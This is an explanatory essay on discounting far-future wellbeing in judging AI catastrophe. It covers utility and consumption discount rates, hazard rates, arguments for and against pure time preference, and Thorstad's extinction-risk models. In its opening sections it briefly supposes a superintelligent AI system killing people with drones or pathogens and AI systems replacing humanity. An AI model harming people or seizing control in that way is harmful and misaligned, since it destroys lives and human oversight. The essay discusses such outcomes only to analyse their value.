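# Discounting the far future: technological disruption, civilisational reset and human extinction in judging AI

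## What do a discount rate, a civilisational reset and human extinction mean here?

Discounting means giving a benefit or a harm less weight the later it comes. Governments do it when they compare the cost of building a flood wall today with the damage it would prevent in forty years. The choice of discount rate matters fairly little over a generation but enormously over a million years. It comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because some of the catastrophes people fear from AI look much alike for the first century and differ only in what happens long afterwards.

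In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) describes a superintelligent AI system that attacks people with drones or engineered pathogens while it undermines finance, farming and government. Torres doubts that anything like this will happen and uses the case to examine what would be bad about it. Everyone dies in Torres's version, but the same kind of attack could also fail partway, or kill a great deal of other life as well as people, and the AI system might or might not still be running at the end.

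### Five ways the disaster could end

The mildest ending is a disruption, in which people stop the attack or it fails by itself. Millions may have died and some countries may need decades to recover, but a technological civilisation keeps running throughout. Somewhere there are still power stations, working hospitals and engineers who know how to build a turbine, and people then repair the damage.

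A civilisational reset destroys advanced civilisation but leaves human survivors. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives an example in which a nuclear war or a pandemic massively reduces the population, the survivors live at subsistence level, and advanced technology never returns. In other cases, the survivors' descendants might rebuild after five hundred years, or after fifty thousand.

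A restart of evolution means that humans die out but other life survives. The name is an exaggeration, because natural selection would continue from any surviving crows, rats and octopuses rather than start again from the first cell. Another technological species might evolve from one of these lineages after a very long time, or might never evolve.

In a replacement, humans die out or permanently lose control, and AI systems continue a civilisation of their own. This requires machines that can keep themselves going, because AI systems that still relied on human miners and electricians would not last long without them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a "technological singularity" as a state in which the world economy no longer needs human input.

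The fifth ending is the loss of all complex life, including animals and plants, and of the AI system. Microbes might survive. Complex organisms would have to evolve again before anything like a civilisation could reappear, and the planet would have to stay habitable long enough for them to do so.

People alive at the time could experience a restart, a lethal replacement and the end of complex life in the same way. Torres separates "going extinct", the process in which people die, from "being extinct", the state afterwards. An AI attack might take weeks, but being extinct has no end date, so the discount rate mostly affects how much weight that later state gets.

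"Human extinction" has more than one meaning. Torres points out that some philosophers use "humanity" for any intelligent life that originated on Earth, or for any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. On the first usage, humanity would not be extinct if an AI system killed every person and survived. In the plain sense, human extinction is the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, whatever comes next. A restart, the end of complex life and any replacement that leaves no people alive all involve extinction in this sense.

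### Discounting wellbeing

If a year of good life counts for 1 per cent less with each year it is delayed, the reductions compound, and after a hundred years its weight is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A benefit a century away must then be about 2.7 times as large as a benefit today to count equally. Economists usually write the continuous version of this calculation, e^(−δt), where e is the constant 2.718…, t is the number of years and δ is the yearly rate. They call this weight the discount factor, and they call δ the utility discount rate because it applies to wellbeing, or "utility".

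At four rates and three distances, the weight left is:

| Years from now | δ = 0% | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.000045 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | about 10⁻¹³⁰²⁹ |

A discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year has little effect over a century, but over a million years it multiplies the value of a life by about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Torres cites an estimate, from writers who put great weight on the far future, that the universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ people. If all of them lived a million years from now, together they would count for far less than one person's headache today. No realistic number of future people could make up for this rate at that distance.

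The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (May 2024) shows the same thing with damage in place of people. At a rate of 1 per cent, a stream of damage that starts in 500 years and lasts a billion years is less bad than one year of the same damage today. Damage that begins now and never stops counts for as much as 100 undiscounted years of it, because the shrinking weights add up to 1 divided by 0.01. Moving the start back by 500 years multiplies that total by e^(−5), or about 0.0067, which gives roughly two-thirds of a year. If the damage lasted only a thousand years instead of a billion, the figure would be practically the same. At 0.1 per cent, the billion-year stream would count for about 600 years.

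The rate does not have to be constant, and Ord's framework allows the weights to follow almost any path over time. But a constant rate is the usual assumption, and it produces the steep decline in the table.

The discount rate, δ, can have two components. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. The hazard rate, h, is the yearly probability that those who would enjoy a future benefit cease to exist. Together they give δ = ρ + h.

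Growiec and Prettner multiply the wellbeing of each future moment by two separate factors, e^(−ρt) for time preference and the probability that humanity still exists at that moment. If the yearly extinction hazard, h, is constant, that probability is e^(−ht), and the product of the two factors is e^(−(ρ+h)t), so the discount rate ρ and the hazard h add up. With h at 0.1 per cent, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century and a 37 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years, and its expected remaining lifespan is 1,000 years.

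The column for 0.1 per cent in the table could describe a planner who cares slightly less about later people, or one who cares about them equally but thinks they may never exist. The first planner's rate is pure time preference, a judgement about value, and philosophers and economists have long disputed whether it should be anything other than zero. The second planner's is a hazard rate, an estimate about the world that evidence can correct and safety measures can lower. Notation can make the two harder to tell apart. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017), a survey of the economics, uses δ for pure time preference alone, and adds a note that the 0.1 per cent in the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate change, was an allowance for extinction.

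It is also easy to count a risk twice. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves the chance of death out of its discount rate because its model already includes mortality separately. Similarly, someone who compares futures with and without the attack described above has already accounted for it, and should not also include its probability in h.

### Discounting money

Most discount rates in public debate apply to goods or money. This consumption discount rate, r, is usually higher than δ, for a reason unrelated to caring less about later people.

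Greaves treats the problem as an investment in which society gives up some consumption today so that people t years from now can have one extra unit. The amount worth giving up depends partly on how much weight later wellbeing gets, and that weight shrinks at the rate δ. It also depends on how much wellbeing the extra unit will produce when it arrives. A hundred dollars does more for someone who lives on a thousand dollars a year than for someone who lives on a hundred thousand. So if people are getting richer, an extra unit of goods does less good the later it arrives.

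Economists measure how quickly this happens with η, the curvature of utility. When η is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to that person. When η is 2, doubling it cuts the value to a quarter. If consumption grows at a yearly rate g, the value of an extra unit falls at the rate η times g. Both declines operate at once, so the rates add:

r = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey equation, after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey.

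A planner can discount money steeply without discounting anyone's wellbeing. If δ is zero, η is 1 and growth is 2 per cent a year, then r is 2 per cent. A century from now people are about 7.4 times richer, so giving them an extra dollar counts for as much as giving someone about 14 cents today. Their wellbeing still counts in full, so curing a headache then is worth exactly as much as curing the same headache now.

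Published values of r vary widely. Greaves puts Stern's at 1.4 per cent and the economist William Nordhaus's at 5 per cent, and she attributes their disagreement about how much to spend on climate change almost entirely to that gap. After a hundred years, the weight is about 0.25 at Stern's rate and about 0.007 at Nordhaus's. Neither rate alone shows how much Stern or Nordhaus discounts wellbeing, because r also depends on growth and curvature.

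Applying such a rate to human extinction would be a mistake. The growth term is there because future people will be richer and so benefit less from an extra dollar. That is no reason to think their lives matter less, and if humanity goes extinct, those richer people will never exist. In a reset, the term becomes negative. If survivors consume a tenth of what people consume today and η is 1, an extra sack of grain would do ten times as much good for them as for us, so r, measured from now until then, falls below δ and may well be negative.

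Greaves explains that the Ramsey equation applies only to marginal projects, which are too small to alter the overall path of the economy. The loss of civilisation would alter that path, so to compare whole futures we have to discount the wellbeing in each one at δ.

### Existential catastrophe, and whose wellbeing counts

Ord calculates the value of a whole future by multiplying the number of people alive at each moment by their average wellbeing and by the discount factor, then adding up the results over time. In this sum, human extinction is a population that drops to zero and stays there. A reset would mean fewer people with worse lives for as long as it lasted.

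Greaves notes that the standard treatment of discounting takes the population as given and compares only how well off people are. Anyone who uses the same formula to compare a future full of people with an empty one also assumes that additional happy lives make the world better, a claim many philosophers reject.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters through its effects on particular people, who in this debate are usually those already alive. On an impersonal view, possible future lives also add to the value of an outcome, or subtract from it if they are bad enough. Bostrom observes that individual deaths stand out from the person-affecting perspective, while risks to humanity as a whole become central from the impersonal one. If everyone alive dies in the same way, a restart of evolution, a replacement and the end of complex life have the same value on a strict person-affecting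 view that counts only existing people. On an impersonal view, the three could differ greatly in value, depending on who comes afterwards and what their lives are like.

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. Growiec and Prettner use Ord's 2020 definition of existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Greaves explains why extinction alone would be a poor definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear without anything terrible happening, if our descendants slowly evolved into a different species. And a permanent worldwide dictatorship could ruin the future without killing off the species.

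Greaves therefore looks at definitions in terms of lost value. One candidate is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But nobody could be sure of recognising such an event at the time, because a dictatorship that looks permanent may collapse after ten years. She leans towards a definition in terms of expected value, which depends on how much the event worsens humanity's prospects given the evidence.

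The difference matters a lot for a reset. If the survivors' descendants rebuild everything within a few thousand years, the reset was probably not an existential catastrophe under the first definition, however many people it killed. Under the second, it may still have been one if rebuilding was unlikely at the time.

A replacement is harder to classify. Greaves argues that it need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors have the intelligence and capacity for wellbeing that made humans matter, or if they create many other beings whose lives go well. Growiec and Prettner count both human extinction and permanent disempowerment as "AI doom" because they measure welfare only from the human perspective. A restart of evolution raises the same issue, but with a long gap before any successors appear. Ord's definition does not settle whether a civilisation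 of intelligent crows would fulfil any of *humanity's* potential.

The choice of discount rate is separate from the question of whose lives count. Someone can hold that only existing people count and still discount the later years of their lives. Bostrom calculates on this basis, with a rate of 3 per cent. Someone else can give full weight to people living a million years from now, provided they will exist anyway, and still see no loss if nobody is born in that time.

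## Should wellbeing count for less because it comes later?

A rate of pure time preference (ρ) of even 0.1 per cent a year reduces the value of a life a million years away to practically nothing, so it matters whether any rate above zero is defensible. Most moral philosophers think none is. The classic statement of this view is in Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). Sidgwick includes animals in the total happiness that utilitarians aim to maximise, because leaving out any sentient being's pleasure would be arbitrary. He includes future people too, writing that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". His one exception is that we are less certain how our actions will affect later people and whether those people will exist at all. This uncertainty is a reason to allow for risk, but it does not justify setting ρ above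 zero.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the paper behind the Ramsey equation, Ramsey (1928) called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He offered no further argument, and later in the paper he still worked out what a positive discount rate would imply.

You don't have to be a utilitarian to reject pure time preference (the δ in the title below). In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the philosopher Mogensen quotes John Rawls, the twentieth century's best-known critic of utilitarianism, who also saw no grounds for it. The paper also quotes Simon Caney, who argues that a person's place in time does not make them less deserving or their needs less pressing.

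Critics of discounting usually argue by applying a discount rate over a very long period. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit imagine someone of twenty-one who learns that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At 1 per cent a year, a life today counts for e^20, or about 485 million, times as much as a life in 2,000 years. A planner using this rate would let 485 million people die in the year 4026 to save one person now, even if those people were certain to exist. A lower rate only delays this result. At 0.1 per cent, the ratio is only 7.4 after 2,000 years, but it reaches 485 million after 20,000 years.

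These numbers are a reason to doubt a constant discount rate, but not the view that all future people matter half as much as we do, because on that view the ratio never rises above two. Ramsey gives the reason economists prefer a constant rate. If in 1928 we discounted the first fifty years steeply and later years gently, we would compare 2000 and 2050 at the gentle rate. People alive in 2000 would compare them at the steep rate, and would abandon the plan we had made for them. Only a constant rate lets successive generations share one set of preferences. In Ramsey's illustration, the weight given to wellbeing halves every century, a rate of about 0.7 per cent, and after 2,000 years about a millionth remains.

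### Futures that never end

The most formal case for a positive rate comes from trying to rank infinite futures. If ρ is zero and people live well for ever, total wellbeing is infinite, and it is no larger if everyone is twice as well off. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, therefore started from conditions that a ranking of endless consumption programmes might satisfy. Continuity means, roughly, that a tiny change to a programme should not move it far in the ranking. Stationarity means that the order of two programmes stays the same if both start a year later. Koopmans also assumed that consumption in one period does not alter the value of consumption in another, that a best and a worst programme exist, and that the ranking meets a sensitivity condition. From these conditions he derived impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes, without assuming it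 directly.

Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, gives a simpler version that uses only continuity and sensitivity, where sensitivity means that a stream must rank higher if it is better at some time and never worse. Together, these conflict with equal treatment. Consider an endless stream of years worth 0, except for one good year worth 1. If timing does not matter, the stream is equally good whether the good year is year 1 or year one billion. But as the good year moves later, the stream eventually matches an all-zero stream over any fixed, finite stretch of years. Continuity then requires the all-zero stream to be at least as good as the stream whose first year is good, which contradicts sensitivity.

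A defender of ρ = 0 can fairly object that this kind of continuity builds in impatience, since it treats two streams as close whenever their differences are remote enough. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, also examined a stricter kind, which measures the distance between two streams by their largest difference in any one period. Under that measure, moving the good year later does not bring the stream any closer to the empty one.

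Equal treatment still creates a problem. Suppose year 1 is worth 0, and the later years include a ladder of values that rises to 1 in ten equal steps, another in a hundred, another in a thousand, and so on without end. If year 1 takes the top value from the thousand-step ladder and every year on that ladder moves down one step, year 1 gains a full unit and a thousand later years each lose a thousandth. The values are the same but in a different order, so an impartial ranking must treat the two streams as equally good. With longer ladders, the losses shrink towards zero. In the limit, year 1 gains a full unit and no year loses anything, yet under continuity we still cannot call this an improvement.

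The conflict arises only if the future is infinite. Over any finite number of years, adding up wellbeing with equal weights is continuous, sensitive and impartial. A constant yearly risk of extinction would also keep the expected total finite without any pure time preference. The results do not determine the size of ρ either, since a billionth of 1 per cent would satisfy Koopmans's conditions as well as 1 per cent does.

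Discounting also amounts to a "dictatorship of the present", as Lauwers (2014) points out in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*. If one future ranks above another after discounting, some finite initial period settles the ranking, and nothing that happens afterwards could reverse it. But Lauwers and the economist William Zame proved that nobody can explicitly construct a ranking that treats generations equally, responds to the welfare of each and compares every pair of infinite streams. An impartial planner may therefore have to leave some endless futures unranked, but can still prefer a long, happy, finite future to extinction next year.

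### What the present would have to save

Arrow called Koopmans's answer "crushing" but admitted that it seems obscure, and he offered a more practical version. Suppose only the first generation can make a certain investment, and each unit of income it gives up produces a small benefit every year for ever. Without discounting, even a tiny yearly benefit adds up over endless later generations to more than the first generation loses. So if the first generation invests anything less than its whole income, it ought to invest more.

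To meet the objection that no such investment exists, Arrow makes the opportunity available to every generation. Let capital earn a constant yearly return α, and leave out extinction risk. The Ramsey equation then says that consumption should grow at g = (α − ρ)/η a year. Capital has to grow at the same rate, and each unit of capital yields α in income, so the share of income to save is g/α:

s = (1 − ρ/α)/η

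With ρ at zero, the share of income that people should save is 1/η, whatever the return on capital. Arrow takes η to be 1.5 or less, so people should save at least two-thirds of their income, which he calls "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". In Ramsey's earlier illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, and he remarked that hardly anyone would suggest so much. Arrow concludes that ρ must be positive and tentatively puts it at about 1 per cent.

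But Arrow's rate of 1 per cent hardly solves his problem. If capital earns 5 per cent and η is 1.5, raising ρ from zero to 1 per cent lowers saving only from 67 to 53 per cent of income. Getting it down to 20 per cent would take a ρ of 3.5 per cent. The high saving rate could just as well come from other parts of the model. With ρ at zero, an η of 5 would also give 20 per cent. The model leaves out inventions that make later people richer without any saving, and Ramsey listed these as a reason to save less.

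Parfit replied instead that if we think no generation has to sacrifice two-thirds of its income, we should say so and limit what morality can demand, rather than pretend that the people who would have benefited matter less. The two views differ when the sacrifice is small. If a modest safety measure now would prevent a disaster in 2,000 years, a limit on sacrifice would not excuse us from taking it, but a 1 per cent discount rate might.

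Arrow ends up near this position. He suggests that each generation may give its own welfare extra weight while treating all later generations, or at least the very distant ones, alike. He cites a survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues in which people gave benefits a hundred years away only slightly more weight than benefits two hundred years away. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the later benefits would get 37 per cent of the weight of the earlier ones. Arrow adds that each generation controls only its own saving and has to guess what the next will do, and that the resulting path of saving can look as if everyone discounted exponentially. This is a prediction about how much generations would save, not a reason to think that a life in the year 4026 is worth less.

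### Children, descendants and strangers

Ramsey was less severe in private. Arrow quotes a talk to friends in Cambridge in which Ramsey said he drew his picture of the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, so the eventual cooling of the universe had a present value of "almost nothing". Distant things look small in a perspective drawing because of where the viewer stands. Mogensen's defence of time preference also depends on a person's position. He cares more about his wife than about other people, but he does not think that they have a lower moral status or that everyone else has a duty to favour her. Similarly, we might have reason to favour people near us in time even if everyone's wellbeing is equally valuable.

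Mogensen calls his version discounting for kinship. The next generation are our children, or our nephews and nieces, and ordinary morality lets us favour them strongly. Our ties to grandchildren are weaker, and they weaken further with each generation. Parfit objected that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds that hard to believe, since most of us would think it worse to divert a runaway trolley onto our own child than onto a stranger.

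A more awkward problem is that the people affected may not be the decision-maker's own descendants. A Norwegian choosing between helping poor Bangladeshis now and helping poor Bangladeshis in 2150 may have no tie to either group, and so no reason of kinship to prefer the earlier one. Mogensen replies that some decisions, including those about risks from AI, belong to the present generation as a whole. He compares this to two mothers who can only act together and can save two of three drowning people. If two of the three are their children, one each, the mothers together have most reason to save those two, although neither has any special reason to save the other's child. Similarly, people alive today are together the ancestors of everyone who will ever live. The argument depends heavily on how a group acquires such reasons, which Mogensen admits he leaves open.

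Even if kinship justifies some discounting, it cannot justify a constant rate. Kinship adds to the concern we owe anybody, and only that extra concern fades over the generations, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. At 1.5 per cent a year, someone 500 years from now has a weight of 1/1,710. Accepting that figure would mean valuing one member of our own group above 1,710 present-day strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. The problem remains even if our group is the whole of present humanity, because we could discover people on another planet and would owe them something too. Mogensen suggests that the weight should never drop below about 1/500.

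A rate of 1.5 per cent reaches that floor after about 417 years. If the weight then stops falling, the two schedules compare as follows:

| Years from now | Constant 1.5% | 1.5% until the weight is 1/500, then flat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 1/1,710 | 1/500 |
| 1,000 | about 1/3,000,000 | 1/500 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁶ | 1/500 |

For a century or two, discounting at a constant rate gives practically the same results with or without the floor. But if a population as large and happy as today's lasted for a million years, its whole future would count for about 67 years of present wellbeing at the constant rate and more than 2,000 with the floor. The gap would be wider if the population grew. Mogensen accepts that the far future could then dominate our decisions, and that people today might owe it very great sacrifices after all. Using the floor also means losing the consistency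 between generations that Ramsey wanted. Mogensen does not mind, because different generations are different people with different loyalties.

In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek look for a broader basis for giving later wellbeing less weight. They start from the fact that people can help those who come after them but not those who came before. They imagine injured miners in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Miners in B can get help from either shaft, while those in A can get it only from others in A. If everyone gave all the injured equal concern, those in B would receive more care in total. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that rescuers in A should favour the injured in A, and that we should likewise favour our contemporaries, because later people cannot help them.

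This is a good reason to leave some future problems to future people, at least those they will be able to deal with. It fails for human extinction, because after an extinction this century there would be nobody left in shaft B to rescue anyone. Only people alive beforehand can prevent it, so the duty falls on us by Beard and Kaczmarek's own principle. Their case also depends on the number of helpers, which is no reason for the weight of a life to shrink by the same percentage every year.

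They do have another argument that points towards a constant rate. They think it would be unfair to make early generations carry most of the burden merely because early investments grow, so they propose that we should have to bear a cost for the future only if the return on it exceeds the long-term interest rate. At 3 per cent, a benefit 500 years away would have to be about 2.6 million times the cost. This test repeats the arithmetic behind the 485 million lives. It also relies on a market price, though no market trades in benefits that far ahead.

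Beard and Kaczmarek think that time preference only slightly weakens the case for preventing extinction, and that it may even strengthen that case relative to the rival aim of making a distant future as large as possible. That is plausible if the weights on later wellbeing level off. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a steady future of any length counts for at most a century of present wellbeing, as in Ord's calculation, though a century of wellbeing for everyone on Earth is still worth a great deal of effort.

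### The rates economists and governments use

Economists disagree about ρ, but few favour a large value. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed about 200 specialists for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5 per cent, while a minority with much higher figures raised the mean to 1.1 per cent. Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent is therefore relatively high. Even at the median rate, held constant, one life today would count as much as about 22,000 lives 2,000 years from now.

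Official rates are mostly consumption discount rates, and none of the American rates below is a value for ρ. Arrow recalls that official guidance set the rate at 10 per cent in 1972, based on a study of corporate investment, and cut it to 7 per cent in 1992. The White House lowered its main rate for judging regulations to 2 per cent in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered a return to the 2003 guidance, which uses 3 and 7 per cent.

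The British Treasury is more explicit. The 2022 edition of its *Green Book*, the manual for appraising public projects, sets a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, made up of 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 1 per cent for catastrophic risk and 2 per cent for growth. The total falls in steps to 1 per cent for effects more than 300 years away. Under supplementary guidance from 2008, analysts repeat the calculation without the 0.5 per cent for projects that irreversibly shift a great deal of wealth between generations.

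Governments hardly discount at all in their policies on nuclear waste. Arrow notes that these policies call for the chance of a leak to be very small over the next ten thousand years.

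## Do the risk of extinction and the limits of prediction justify discounting?

A planner who sets pure time preference at zero still has to allow for the chance that later generations never exist. The Stern Review uses a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, which gives humanity about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century. This rate makes sense for a flood wall, since the wall does no good if nobody is left to live behind it.

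The same rate looks much less modest over longer periods. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay about how much extinction risk should reduce our concern for the far future, calculates that Stern's rate would give humanity a 99.3 per cent chance of dying out within 5,000 years. Humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years, which is about how long people have already been farming. The rate makes extinction nearly certain because it assumes that the annual risk never falls and that we know exactly how large it is.

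### When every century is equally dangerous

If the yearly hazard is constant, people who survive a century can expect as many further years as the people who began it, which is 1,000 at Stern's rate. Removing all risk of extinction for the next hundred years, but not afterwards, would therefore add one century to humanity's expected future, whatever the hazard. The total would rise from 1,000 years to 1,100 at Stern's rate, and from 100 years to 200 if the hazard were ten times higher.

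The philosopher David Thorstad develops this point in *High risk, low reward*, using a model he takes from Ord. Let v be the value of a century of human life and q the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity survives the first i centuries with probability (1 − q)^i, so if we count only the centuries it survives, the expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)² + … = v(1 − q)/q

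The whole future is worth four centuries when q is 20 per cent, and nearly a thousand centuries when q is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from q to (1 − f)q. The chance of surviving the century rises by fq. For those who survive, this century and everything after it are together worth v/q. The gain is therefore

fq × v/q = fv

The risk, q, cancels out because a higher risk makes the disaster more likely but shortens the future we would save by the same factor. Removing this century's risk completely (f = 1) gains v, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 1 per cent.

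Even one century of human life has great value. Eight billion people would live 800 billion years in that time, so cutting this century's extinction risk by a hundredth would be worth 8 billion years of life. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else we could do. A project that cut the risk by a trillionth would gain less than one year of life, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

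Pessimism about extinction can even weaken the case for preventing it. If a given budget reduces the risk by one percentage point whatever its initial level, the gain is 0.01v/q. That is half a century's value when the risk is 2 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century's value when it is 20 per cent.

Assuming that later centuries are more valuable strengthens the case for reducing risk less than one might expect. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth gains the value of half a present-day century. If it grows with the square of that number, the gain is 4.5 centuries. For a risk of 0.2 per cent, the same cut would gain 50 centuries with proportional growth and almost 50,000 with quadratic growth. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, would gain only five-ninths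 of a century at a risk of 20 per cent.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to an actual estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated in 2017 that spending $250 billion on biosecurity could save a year of life for $18 to $50, on one of their three models. They assumed humanity would otherwise last another million years. Thorstad adds a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century from all causes and assumes the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century. The cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life. If the total risk is 1 per cent per century, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life.

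### If the danger passes

All of this depends on later centuries being as dangerous as this one. Thorstad also considers a "time of perils", in which the risk is 20 per cent per century for a while and then drops for good. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries of present human life:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
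|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

In the last column, safety comes too late to make a difference, because humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty such centuries. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to put everything into surviving if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, they might as well enjoy the time left.

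Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short. New technology created most of the present risk, and future technology will be more powerful. Ord hopes, as the astronomer Carl Sagan did, that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would reduce the risk enough. A united world government would have less than seven times as many citizens to protect as India or China, each of which already contains more than 15 per cent of the world's people. Safety technology can also create dangers, since equipment that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

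He discusses a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies spend more on safety as they get richer, and the risk eventually falls towards zero. The risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas rogue AI and engineered diseases come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources in the best possible way, but in practice each country would rather let others pay to prevent extinction.

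Some developments could lower the risk of extinction. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth, and AI systems might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for a very long time. Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period.

These developments can matter even if nobody is confident that any of them will happen. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, which it describes as a subjective judgement. Suppose humanity, if it survives this century, has a 5 per cent chance of then being safe for a million years. Its expected future after surviving is at least 500 centuries, so removing a 20 per cent risk of extinction this century gains at least 100 centuries instead of one. For the prospect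 of safety to add only one century to that gain, its probability would have to be about 1 in 2,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure that safety will not come.

A constant hazard rate may also be wrong for AI. Nuclear war is possible every year that the weapons exist, so the danger accumulates. The arrival of superintelligent AI might instead be a single transition that humanity either survives or doesn't. Such systems may also turn out to be impossible, in which case the danger never existed and we would be wrong to count it again every century. Still, some risk could remain after a successful transition, because people might later steal or alter a system that was safe when its developers built it.

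The essay adds that the risk of a catastrophe justifies discounting a policy's benefits only if it would wipe out all the beneficiaries. The right hazard rate therefore depends on who benefits. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Other species would probably outlive a disease that killed every human, and a policy that protects wild animals could go on protecting them with nobody left to enforce it.

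### When the hazard rate itself is uncertain

Estimates of h differ widely. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Discounting at the average of the rates we consider possible gives the wrong answer over long periods.

Weitzman (1998) showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that when future interest rates are uncertain, we should average the discount factors instead of the rates. A discount factor is the weight given to a benefit t years from now. A high rate soon shrinks its factor to almost nothing, so the average eventually depends only on the lowest rate.

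Suppose there are even odds that h is 1 per cent a year or 0.001 per cent a year. The average rate is about 0.5 per cent. The chance of surviving t years is

½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.00001t)

| Years from now | Chance of survival | Chance of survival at the average rate | Effective yearly hazard at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.001% |
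| 10,000 | 0.45 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ | 0.001% |

The effective hazard falls even though neither possible rate changes, because survival is evidence for the lower one. If people are still around after a century, the probability that the higher rate is correct has dropped from 50 to 27 per cent, and after 500 years it is below 1 per cent. The expected length of the future is about 50,000 years, compared with 200 at the average rate. Even if the low rate had only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, the expected length would be about 1,100 years.

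Economists argued about this for years in the case of interest rates. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that if planners convert every cost and benefit into its monetary value at a future date instead of today, the same averaging makes the discount rate rise towards its highest possible value. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though economists still disagree about why. Freeman (2010) proved that the rival method can lead a planner to reject projects that would increase expected wellbeing. The puzzle does not arise for a hazard rate, because humanity's chance of surviving until the year 3000 is the average of its chances under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis.

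Weitzman's argument does not refute Thorstad's result on its own. If the hazard is constant, removing it for a century adds exactly one century to humanity's expected future at either rate, so the average gain is also one century. But uncertainty about the rate matters a lot if the danger is a single event on top of the ordinary hazard. With even odds on the two rates, a one-off 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI would shorten humanity's expected future by about 5,000 years. If the hazard were fixed at the average of the two rates, the loss would be 20 years. So a lot depends on whether AI is a danger that humanity has to get through once or the first of an endless series.

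### The paradox of doom

A high hazard rate might also change how people behave. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a population in which each person has a constant yearly chance m of dying individually, and everyone faces a yearly chance h of dying together. A selfish person discounts future consumption at about m + h and does not care which of the two kills them.

For someone who cares equally about the whole family line, individual deaths matter less because children replace the dead. If the birth rate is b, this person's discount rate is roughly h + m − b. In a stable population, births offset deaths and only h remains. Having more children doesn't reduce h, because extinction would kill them too. Growiec and Prettner get the same long-run rate for a planner who adds up the wellbeing of all humanity. They also consider the "selfish gene" view, on which a child replaces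 only about half of a parent's genes. On that view, births offset only part of m, and h still counts in full.

With a yearly death rate of 1 per cent and an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, the selfish person discounts at about 1.1 per cent and the family-minded person at 0.1 per cent. If warnings about AI persuade both that the extinction risk is 1 per cent, the selfish person's rate roughly doubles, to 2 per cent, while the family-minded person's rises tenfold, to 1 per cent.

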